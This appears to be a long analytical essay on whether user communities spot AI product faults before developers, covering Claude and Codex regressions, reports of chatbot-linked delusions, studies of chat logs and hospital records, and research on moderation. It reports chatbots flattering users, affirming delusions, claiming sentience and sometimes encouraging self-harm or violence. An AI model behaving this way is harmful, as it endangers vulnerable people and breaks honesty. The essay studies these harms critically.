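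Anthropic acknowledged that on 29 August it had both a surge in complaints and a record of its own server changes, but had no clear way to connect them and did not immediately see that they were related. Users couldn't have made the connection because they didn't know about the server change.

Users correctly noticed that quality had fallen, but many were wrong about the cause. A user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), pointed out that the problems overlapped with new usage limits that took effect on 28 August, and doubted Anthropic's statement that it never degrades quality on purpose. This suspicion was reasonable given what outsiders could see, and a change in how Anthropic distributed load did make one of the faults worse. But deliberate cost-cutting would not easily explain why Thai characters appeared in an English answer.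 The blogger also made the fair point that, whatever the company's intent, users "experience results".

Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), its status page log of the incident, for "detailed community reports" that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Stray foreign characters are among the easiest problems to report in detail, because one screenshot is enough. Anthropic has since added a check for them to its release process.

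### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The third case was harder to untangle. Three separate changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates, and one of them was a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives this sequence, apart from the entry for 2 April:

- 4 March: Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks before acting, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the product announced the change.
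- Early March: the company began investigating complaints about quality.
- 26 March: an update meant to save money and time introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning.
- 2 April: a customer filed a long statistical complaint on the tool's public issue tracker.
- 7 April: Anthropic reversed the effort change.
- 10 April: it fixed the forgetting bug.
- 16 April: it added an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short.
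- 20 April: it removed the instruction, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.
- 23 April: it published the postmortem.

The forgetting bug shows how a fault can get past a developer with good tests. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made a change. The update was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on. Claude had less and less record of its reasons for what it was doing, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Other users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both problems, because each clearing also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

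The bug passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment made it hard to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the customer version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

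#### The analysis of 6,852 session files

The statistical complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (vibecodehq.pages.dev). The text is also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The complaint's analysis, which Claude produced, covers 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code leaves on a user's computer, from 30 January to 1 April.

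The main finding was that Claude was reading much less code before changing it. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand actions. Few forum users measure their own baseline like this, and these figures are far more useful to an engineer than a post about Claude getting lazy.

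However, the numbers don't fit the timing of Anthropic's three changes very well. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the forgetting bug and none of the third fault. At least two other things may have caused much of the decline. Anthropic released a new model on 9 February, Opus 4.6, which sets its own thinking time. The customer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

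A user's script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because the user wrote the script in response to the bad behaviour and added each phrase after a specific incident. The earlier count of zero therefore partly reflects how the script was made.

The analysis also wrongly attributed the problems to a change in early March, when Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users. Complaints had grown as the hiding spread. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not how much the model thought. He pointed instead to the new model and to the lower effort setting, which he defended as a "sweet spot" for most users. He didn't mention the forgetting bug.

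The logs could be used to test the popular theory that Anthropic was rationing Claude's thinking at busy times. If it was, Claude should have thought least during American working hours, but after 8 March it thought about 18% less outside those hours than during them. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was rationing thinking, because there were dips at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time. If either a daytime or an evening dip would count as support, the analysis doesn't test the theory.

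Users who suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose were still partly right this time. The company had chosen to reduce Claude's thinking to shorten waits, and its own tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence. It had announced the change, but one user in the discussion under Cherny's reply didn't know about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work.

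The long wait for an explanation did lasting damage to users' trust. Users told Fortune (2026) that they had cancelled subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. InfoQ (2026) found that even after the postmortem, some users thought latency was "a convenient excuse". Others complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, an issue the postmortem didn't address.

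Anthropic credited users who had used the tool's feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online with allowing it to find and fix the problems. Its admission that its own tests had failed is stronger evidence that the reports mattered than its thanks, because a company that has just annoyed its customers has reason to thank them warmly but not to invent such a failure.

### How long the faults lasted

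| Fault | Began | Days until fixed | Days until publicly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 3 (partial), 5 (full) | 3 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 3 (Opus), 8 (Sonnet 4) | 4 (Opus) |
| Claude: discarded words | 25 August 2025 | 10 (Haiku 3.5), 18 (Opus 3) | 15 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 34 | 50 |
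| Claude Code: forgetting | 26 March 2026 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 4 | 7 |

The fix for misrouted requests took another two weeks to reach every platform. The table doesn't show how quickly users noticed each fault, because none of the postmortems includes the date of the first complaint.

Developers admitted the flattery problem fastest, probably because everyone received the same update within two days and could see the flattery in a single reply. They were slower to admit faults that affected only some users, because complaints contradicted one another. In all of Anthropic's cases, the company fixed the fault before explaining it publicly, so a user who read only its public statements would have thought it slower to act than it was.

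For two of the seven faults, the flattery and the lower effort setting, the developer had some warning of its own before release and went ahead anyway. Users could therefore have noticed at most five of the faults first. The number may be lower, because Anthropic undid the fault in Opus 4.1 within three days and hasn't explained how it learned of the problem.

### Complaints that came to nothing

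These cases are well known because the users turned out to be right. Developers rarely write long postmortems about faults that didn't exist, so a collection of postmortems will mostly contain cases where users were right. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the August 2025 admission notable because such complaints often prove unfounded.

Willison had recorded an example a year earlier, in August 2024, when users were complaining that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. He quotes Anthropic's reply that an initial investigation showed no widespread issues and that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. The complaints were probably a false alarm, but the later cases weaken Anthropic's evidence, because its tests in 2025 and 2026 also found nothing at first.

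The best-documented counterexample concerns Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Complaints about it grew around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. For example, in a thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, users agreed with one another about what may have been several different problems. One person's program kept hanging, another found Codex almost unusable for even the smallest tasks, someone wrote "Me too", and someone else was glad not to be the only one.

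OpenAI saw nothing wrong in its main metrics or in its staff's use, but it assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. The team moved all employees to the version that customers used, removed more than 60 optional settings from the software and sorted through over 100 reports a day. On 31 October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but had found smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long conversations lost accuracy each time the program summarised them to save space, and people were having more such conversations. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

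The search had missed a real regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch traced it to a security measure that shipped on 1 October. When Codex started up, it silently deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Scientific programs launched through Codex then fell back on much slower methods, and one benchmark took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The regression affected only people with particular setups, so it would hardly show up in an average. Complaints were already growing in September, so it can't have started them, but it probably added to them.

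The Codex complaints were mostly a false alarm about a general decline, but they included correct reports of small faults and at least one serious fault that affected a minority of users. This mix makes it hard to judge how well the users detected problems. A week's search found several bugs in Codex, and any service of that size probably has a few at any time. If engineers look hard enough after each wave of complaints, they will nearly always find something, and the users will seem to have been right.

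A fair test would therefore have to start from the complaints, before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers would choose several products and a fixed period, decide in advance how large a rise in complaints counts as a wave, and keep every wave that qualified. They would then need to know several things about each:

- whether anyone investigated, since "nobody looked" is a different result from "nobody found anything"
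- whether the fault that turned up matches the complaints in product, date and symptoms
- when the developer's staff first saw signs of it in their own data
- how it compares with faults from the same period that drew no complaints at all.

Outsiders could do the first part by collecting public posts, but only developers have the internal alarms and the full record of changes. Developers would also have to search just as hard for bugs in some weeks when nobody was complaining. If they found as many small bugs in those weeks, finding one after a wave of complaints would be weak evidence that users had noticed it.

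## How reports of AI-related delusions spread in 2025

Engineers could eventually trace complaints about ChatGPT flattering people, or Claude dropping words, to a change they had made. Delusions are harder to date because they grow over days or weeks, and the person affected may be delighted with the chatbot throughout. The sequence below therefore shows when people reported the harm rather than when it began.

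- August 2023: Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.
- Spring 2025: users of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community about the product, told stories about their partners and relatives in a thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis".
- 4 May: *Rolling Stone* published interviews with people who had similar stories.
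- 20 May: the OECD's incident monitor added an entry.
- June: the moderators of r/accelerate announced their bans. Late in the month the news site Futurism reported that people had ended up in psychiatric hospitals against their will, a story preserved in Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*.
- July: the moderators of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, posted about similar submissions. A prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a breakdown, which alarmed others in the industry, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*.
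- 27 October: OpenAI published initial estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.
- March to October 2026: researchers published studies of chat logs, interviews and hospital records.

### Who was first

In 2023, Østergaard was the first to raise the concern that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. He had tried chatbots himself and had a gut feeling about this risk, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*. His editorial described imagined cases, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot, as Dolan explains in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025). Østergaard had no real cases, and his later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, describes the 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation".

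Other people had seen parts of the problem earlier. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2021 a man took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the queen, after a Replika chatbot had played along with his belief that he was an assassin. McGill University's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"* recounts both episodes. It still says that Reddit users reported the recent wave before journalists or academics did, but qualifies this with "as far as I can see".

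Østergaard warned of such delusions and explained how they might arise in an editorial that few people read at first. Dolan writes that it was getting roughly 100 views a month, and that this rose to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, after the stories from Reddit had reached the press. Østergaard had been receiving private messages from chatbot users and their relatives since 2023. Forum users then supplied a public collection of cases in the r/ChatGPT thread, where strangers could compare their experiences.

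It is harder to say whether users noticed the problem before OpenAI did. According to Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, the company didn't answer *Rolling Stone*'s questions. Futurism later asked what people should do if a loved one had a breakdown after using ChatGPT, and got no response either. OpenAI published its estimates almost six months after the *Rolling Stone* article, but didn't say when its staff first noticed such conversations.

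The reports spread quickly, but the number of independent sources grew more slowly. The OECD's entry *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* draws on Reddit testimonies and the *Rolling Stone* article, which also drew on Reddit. An AI-generated explanation in the entry describes the testimonies and expert comments as "confirming the harm".

### What the posts contained that tests did not

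Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, but not other mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it was adding these. By then it had built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to produce bad answers, so the 27% is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that the earlier version had a large fault that testing could find.

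Many of the forum accounts came from relatives, who could describe what happened away from the screen, which a safety test of the chatbot would not have recorded. Tangermann summarises *Rolling Stone* interviews in which a 41-year-old woman said her marriage had ended after her husband became obsessed with ChatGPT, which called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". He cried as he read her its messages, and he believed that someone was watching him. Another man's wife was remaking her life as a spiritual adviser with ChatGPT's help.

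Some users also described the problem precisely enough that a developer could have tested for it in May 2025. One Reddit user, who has schizophrenia and was stable on medication, wrote that ChatGPT would keep affirming their thoughts if they became psychotic. According to McGill University, researchers in London later ran a similar test. They took eight language models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user expressed delusions openly or subtly. Every model encouraged the delusions at least some of the time.

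Twelve turns is still short compared with the conversations people were describing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in April 2026, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and argues for assessing whole conversations rather than where they end. *DelusionEval* (2026) likewise argues for tests that reflect long, realistic use by vulnerable people. Relatives had already described changes over weeks.

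The accounts also had words in common. DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They're Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025) mentions the title "spark bearer", and other people wrote about awakenings, sacred missions and spirals. When strangers' chatbots use the same odd words, the model may be producing them, or the users may be copying one another.

### Adele Lopez's survey

In September 2025 Adele Lopez published a survey that bears on both explanations. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of public user accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, comparing what people posted before and after they became involved with an "awakened" chatbot. Lopez recorded 115 specific cases on Reddit and saw many more.

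The cases tended to follow a similar course. Someone, often using a long-inactive Reddit account, announced that their chatbot had woken up. The person then posted manifestos and poems written by the chatbot, and sometimes founded a forum for similar chatbots. In some cases the chatbot eventually wrote almost everything posted under the person's name. The texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and an inner flame, and many included the triangular symbols of alchemy.

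Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sharp rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. Because of this timing, Lopez suspected the update of 27 March more than the notorious one in late April. If that is correct, OpenAI's return to the March version did little to help these users, because most of their problems seem to have begun under it.

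The dates alone can't establish this, because they show when people began to post, which may be weeks after they began to believe. Some users also credited a memory feature that OpenAI released on 10 April, although Lopez thought this was too late to explain the start of the rise. GPT-4o was the default model, so it would probably have dominated a list of cases even if other models had been just as harmful. Lopez did see activity fall in August, around the time that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

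The shared vocabulary is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Users passed around "seed" prompts meant to bring out the same kind of character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Two people who wrote about spirals might therefore have pasted in the same text. But some users were upset to find strangers publishing what they had thought were their own discoveries, which suggests they had not knowingly copied them. Some of the vocabulary probably spread through shared prompts, and some probably arose without them.

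Lopez had no fixed rule for which accounts to include and no comparison group, and admitted to not being very organised about collecting data. Lopez concluded that most of the users in the 115 cases did not have psychosis. Lopez thought most of the relationships were harmful because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but a reader objected that nothing in the survey supported the word "most". Lopez guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

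### The Human Line Project

While Lopez read public posts, Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, was asking people for their stories. A relative of his had been involuntarily hospitalised for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, and Brisson found little help. He searched Reddit for posts about similar experiences and invited people to describe theirs in a Google form. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how this grew into the Human Line Project.

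In the first week Brisson wrote to about 25 people and got around ten responses, which together described six deaths or hospitalisations. A handful of people then began talking in a Reddit chat. One of them was Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. The chat grew unwieldy and moved to Discord, where members now hold weekly audio calls and focus on supporting one another.

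The group had around 200 members in August 2026, including relatives and friends, so the figure is not a count of people who had delusions. NPR mentions involuntary hospitalisations, disappearances and deaths among the worst cases but gives no running total of any of them.

These accounts are self-reported or reported by a relative, and they can't be used to estimate how often AI-related delusions lead to hospitalisation or death. Brisson wrote to people whose posts resembled his own family's experience, and more than half didn't reply. The six deaths or hospitalisations among about ten responses do show that some of the harm was grave.

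Publicity also affects who comes forward. James, a man in New York State who goes by his middle name, spent $900 on a computer to free what he took to be a sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still working on this in the summer of 2025, when he read a *New York Times* article about Brooks and recognised himself within a few paragraphs. He contacted the group and is now one of its moderators. If many people joined as he did, a rise in membership after an article partly reflects how many people read it.

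### The Stanford studies of 2026

Unlike self-reports, chat logs don't depend on memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to apply them to every message.

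The researchers checked the language model's labels on 560 messages and found that it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the humans. The model scored only 0.08 at identifying when chatbots misrepresented their abilities, so counts of that behaviour are not very reliable.

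The logs largely bear out what relatives had described:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.
- Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another.
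- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average.
- The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%.
- They confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. The chatbot encouraged the user in a third of cases, although another passage puts this at 17%.

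One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, three members of the team (Mehta, Moore and Anthis, 2026) also examined whether the user or the chatbot drives a conversation towards delusion. They built a statistical model in which each side's messages can influence both sides' later messages, and each influence can build up or fade. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the human was the main driver. Users tended to cause sudden jumps in delusional content, while chatbots kept it going. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that a conversation can remain delusional partly because the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already said.

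For a third study, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for 60 to 90 minutes each, and had 15 participants by April 2026. Participants described believing they had a mission to save others and dismissing the worries of people close to them. One refused to give up chatbots because of how productive they were.

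#### Where the participants came from

None of these studies is independent of the support communities. Moore and colleagues recruited many of their participants through the Human Line Project, and they thank Brisson and Brooks for making introductions. They found others through their own survey, word of mouth and journalists, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community of people who had been through such episodes. According to the chat-log paper, concurrent interviews covered many of the same participants.

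The logs are still much better evidence than forum posts, because researchers could read what the chatbot wrote and journalists had checked some of the events described. The studies confirm that these conversations took place and show in detail how they went. They can't show that such conversations are common, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed.

The logs also lack a comparison group, because Moore and colleagues left out those that showed no sign of delusion. That made sense for a study of what delusional conversations look like, but plenty of people discuss consciousness with a chatbot and are fine. Without their logs, nobody can tell which of the 28 behaviours are dangerous and which were just normal in long conversations with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues warn against using the codes to identify delusional conversations.

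### How common it is

OpenAI had data on total usage, which the communities lacked. It estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. NPR calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be about 560,000 people, but could not verify OpenAI's percentage.

The estimate is very sensitive to detection errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is really in such a crisis, and a detector flags that person but also wrongly flags six others. The reported rate would be 0.07%, and six of the seven flags would be wrong, even though the detector classified more than 99.9% of the healthy users correctly. It could also miss people, such as someone who calmly discusses a divine mission as if it were a work project.

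Even a perfect detector would count different cases from those the forums described. The 0.07% includes people with psychosis whose use of ChatGPT has no part in their illness. It may leave out people with a single false belief and no other symptoms, who account for much of what the forums call AI psychosis.

Two groups of psychiatrists have searched patients' records for signs of harm from chatbots. In Denmark, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness and found 38 whose condition seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The researchers found 181 mentions of chatbots in patients' notes, according to Futurism. In the United States, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence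 Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Among 215,712 patients, they identified 28 with psychosis that chatbot use appeared to have worsened.

| Source | Who was counted | Out of whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's users in a given week | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to worsen | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
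| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |
| Human Line Project | About 200 members, including relatives | Unknown | None |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | Unknown | None |

The two figures of 0.07% match by coincidence. A share of patients over more than three years can't confirm a share of users or messages in a week, although Bergson and colleagues write that their result "converges" with OpenAI's. Both hospital figures are probably too low, because a patient's notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a clinician asked. The Danish team saw such mentions increase over time and thought greater awareness among staff partly explained this.

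### Whether the chatbots caused the delusions

Specialists disagree mostly about how much a chatbot adds to an illness that was already developing. Nate Sharadin of the Center for AI Safety suggested in *Rolling Stone* that people with existing tendencies had found a constant companion to share their delusions with. Brooks, however, says he had no history of mental health problems. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he calls his opinion uninteresting until someone tests it.

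The Vanderbilt records give some support to Sharadin's view. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In another six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point.

Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among patients with psychosis who used chatbots for harmless things such as finding recipes. Chatbots may bring on a first episode sooner or make it worse. Or people in the early stages of psychosis who are not yet in treatment may spend more time talking to chatbots. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using hospital notes.

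A chatbot's appearance in a delusion doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to it. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of using a chatbot. Psychiatrists have also seen older technology appear in delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires.

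Individual cases often have several plausible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, describes a patient who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast the patient's symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The drug, the lack of sleep and the chatbot may all have contributed. Østergaard suspects that chatbots could also feed mania by keeping people awake and matching their racing thoughts.

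Clinicians writing in 2026 mostly accept that chatbots can reinforce delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, provisionally propose that a person's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. There is still little evidence for such proposals. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from the same month, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

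The forum users of spring 2025 were right that something was happening, and much of their description matches the logs. They couldn't find out how common it was. They called it "ChatGPT induced", but psychiatrists still haven't established that ChatGPT caused it.

OpenAI didn't need to know whether chatbots were causing delusions before acting on the reports. A chatbot that tells a frightened person that the conspiracy they fear is real is giving a bad answer, even if that person would have become ill anyway. The cause matters more for deciding who is liable, whom to warn, and whether changing the chatbot will prevent illness or only stop the chatbot from making it worse.

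OpenAI is also in the best position to investigate the cause. It could run its detector over conversations from before and after the updates of 27 March and 24 April 2025, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o that August. If the share of users with signs of psychosis rose after the updates and fell after the withdrawal, that would be much stronger evidence than any collection of stories. In October 2025 OpenAI published a single estimate, with no earlier figures for comparison.

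## What communities miss and when they raise false alarms

Forum users were right about chatbot delusions in 2025, but that is little evidence of how far to trust their next warning. A developer or regulator would want to know how many harms communities miss and how often they report harms that don't exist. The closest evidence comes from research on content moderation, which compares what moderators did with what people had posted. Most of it concerns insults, spam and AI-written text, so it can show how well volunteers notice things, but its figures don't apply to faults in AI products.

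### How much moderators catch

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates the share of rule-breaking comments that Reddit's moderators remove. The researchers looked for eight kinds of comment that nearly all large subreddits forbid, including personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography. Software trained on past removals flagged suspicious comments from 97 popular subreddits, and paid annotators checked a sample of them. The researchers also read 1,000 comments the software had not flagged, found that about 1% broke a rule, and adjusted their estimate accordingly.

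Reddit moderators removed 4.86% of the rule-breaking comments posted between May 2016 and March 2017, and 10.54% of those posted in the last three weeks of December 2020. Both figures predate ChatGPT and Reddit's newer moderation tools, so today's rate could be quite different.

Moderators can notice a trend even when they catch only a small share of the relevant posts. Seeing ten out of a hundred posts about the same strange chatbot behaviour is enough to raise a suspicion. But their counts are unreliable because the share they catch varies so much. In 2016–17 they removed 34.53% of the comments with pornographic links but only 4.13% of the misogynistic or vulgar ones. Software can recognise a link, but a person has to read a comment to recognise an insult, and the same is true of a post about harm from a chatbot.

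Among the comments that moderators left up, the share that broke a rule fell from 6.25% to 4.28% between the two periods. Together with the removal rates, this implies that, as a share of all comments, rule-breaking fell by about a quarter while removals for it rose by more than half. Someone who saw only the removals would have concluded that behaviour was getting worse. The same caution applies to the r/accelerate bans, since moderators who have started looking for deluded users will ban more of them even if no more arrive.

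Moderators may have read some of the remaining comments and chosen to leave them up. Park and colleagues judged each comment without its surrounding conversation, and some subreddits tolerate vulgarity.

Moderators also have little help counting the posts they handle. Of the 106 moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey who used the queue, 56 described working through it in order at least some of the time. An item disappears from the queue as soon as a moderator acts on it, and one moderator complained that a user's log can contain up to three entries for the same post. A moderator who wanted to know how many chatbot posts arrived last month would probably have to keep a private tally.

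Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. In about one case in seven, two moderators, or a moderator and a bot, made opposite decisions about whether to remove something. In most of these disputes, a bot removed a comment and a human later restored it. The logs stop in November 2022 and come mainly from political or otherwise contentious forums, where disagreement is probably more common than elsewhere.

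Alipour and colleagues also found that language models did worse on disputed cases than undisputed ones. That is a reason to be cautious about letting Reddit's Rules Hub remove posts without a human check, especially as Horne says the tool will reach more communities later in 2026.

Moderators often can't find out what they have missed. In the summer of 2023, for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of more than 100 subreddits in total about how they spotted AI-written posts. Twelve relied on telltale wording or form, and six looked at the author's earlier posts. Six pasted suspicious text into detection software, although one moderator had found that a detector flagged every poem as AI. The moderators mostly thought their methods worked for the time being. But a moderator of r/news, whose words gave the paper its title, could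 see only the obvious cases and assumed there were many others.

Lloyd and colleagues didn't test whether the moderators' methods were accurate. The moderators could hardly have tested them either, since few people who post AI-written text will admit it. Accusing the wrong person also does harm. One moderator, quoted in a later version of *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, sometimes watched a suspect for a while before deciding whether to ban them.

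### A community that learns whether it was right

Members of r/RealOrAI try to tell whether pictures, videos and recordings are genuine or AI-made. For some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot, which reveals it after 12 hours. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) used these answers to check the community's guesses on 285 posts.

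The community was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-made items and wrongly called 55 of the 166 genuine ones AI, so more than a third of its "AI" verdicts were wrong.

Members also grew more suspicious over the year. They got better at catching AI-made items but worse at recognising genuine ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Something similar could happen in a forum about a chatbot. After a developer admits to a serious regression, users have good reason to suspect another, and they may start treating an ordinary bad answer as proof of one.

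Small discussions did especially badly. In threads with exactly three comments that gave a reason for a verdict, the majority was right in only 9 of 20, mostly because commenters leaned towards "AI" and two of them could outvote the third. With four or more such comments, the majority was right 85% of the time, though there were only 27 of these threads. Tracing an item to its source gives some of the best evidence available, but commenters had done this in only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons. For someone who thinks a chatbot has got worse, the nearest equivalent would be to rerun a saved request and compare the answers.

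Guesses on r/RealOrAI are easier to check than complaints about a chatbot, but they may be harder to get right, because people like to submit items that will fool others. Users who complain about a chatbot seldom learn whether they were right, so they have less chance to correct themselves. However, r/RealOrAI members became too suspicious even though they got answers within a day.

### LessWrong's queue

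LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, is one of the few communities where a moderator's impression can be compared with a count. Its moderators are staff, not volunteers, and also develop the site's software, so they are better placed than most to track submissions.

In July 2025 one moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average of about 8 a day in the previous month, up from less than 1 in the past. The first moderator found this puzzling, because there were usually about 30 new users to deal with each morning. The moderators may have been lumping different kinds of user together, or repeatedly putting off a tedious job until several days' posts had piled up. Eight months later, the same moderator remembered the July estimate as 15 to 20.

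Even so, LessWrong was receiving many more of these posts. The rise is too large for such errors to explain, and it fits the sharp increase that Adele Lopez saw on Reddit from April 2025.

The number of people affected is much harder to estimate, because chatbots were sending them to LessWrong. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, where to post this sort of material, and every one suggested the site. Some of these checks were weak because the reader had previously mentioned LessWrong on the account they used. But if chatbots were regularly recommending the site, an eightfold rise in posts might mean that eight times as many people held such beliefs, or that chatbots had become eight times as likely to mention LessWrong.

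Another reader was alarmed that LessWrong alone was getting 10 to 20 people a day. That worry would be reasonable if people chose their own forum, because a small site would then get only a small share of the total. But if chatbots send a large proportion of them to LessWrong, the total could be much closer to the number who reach the site.

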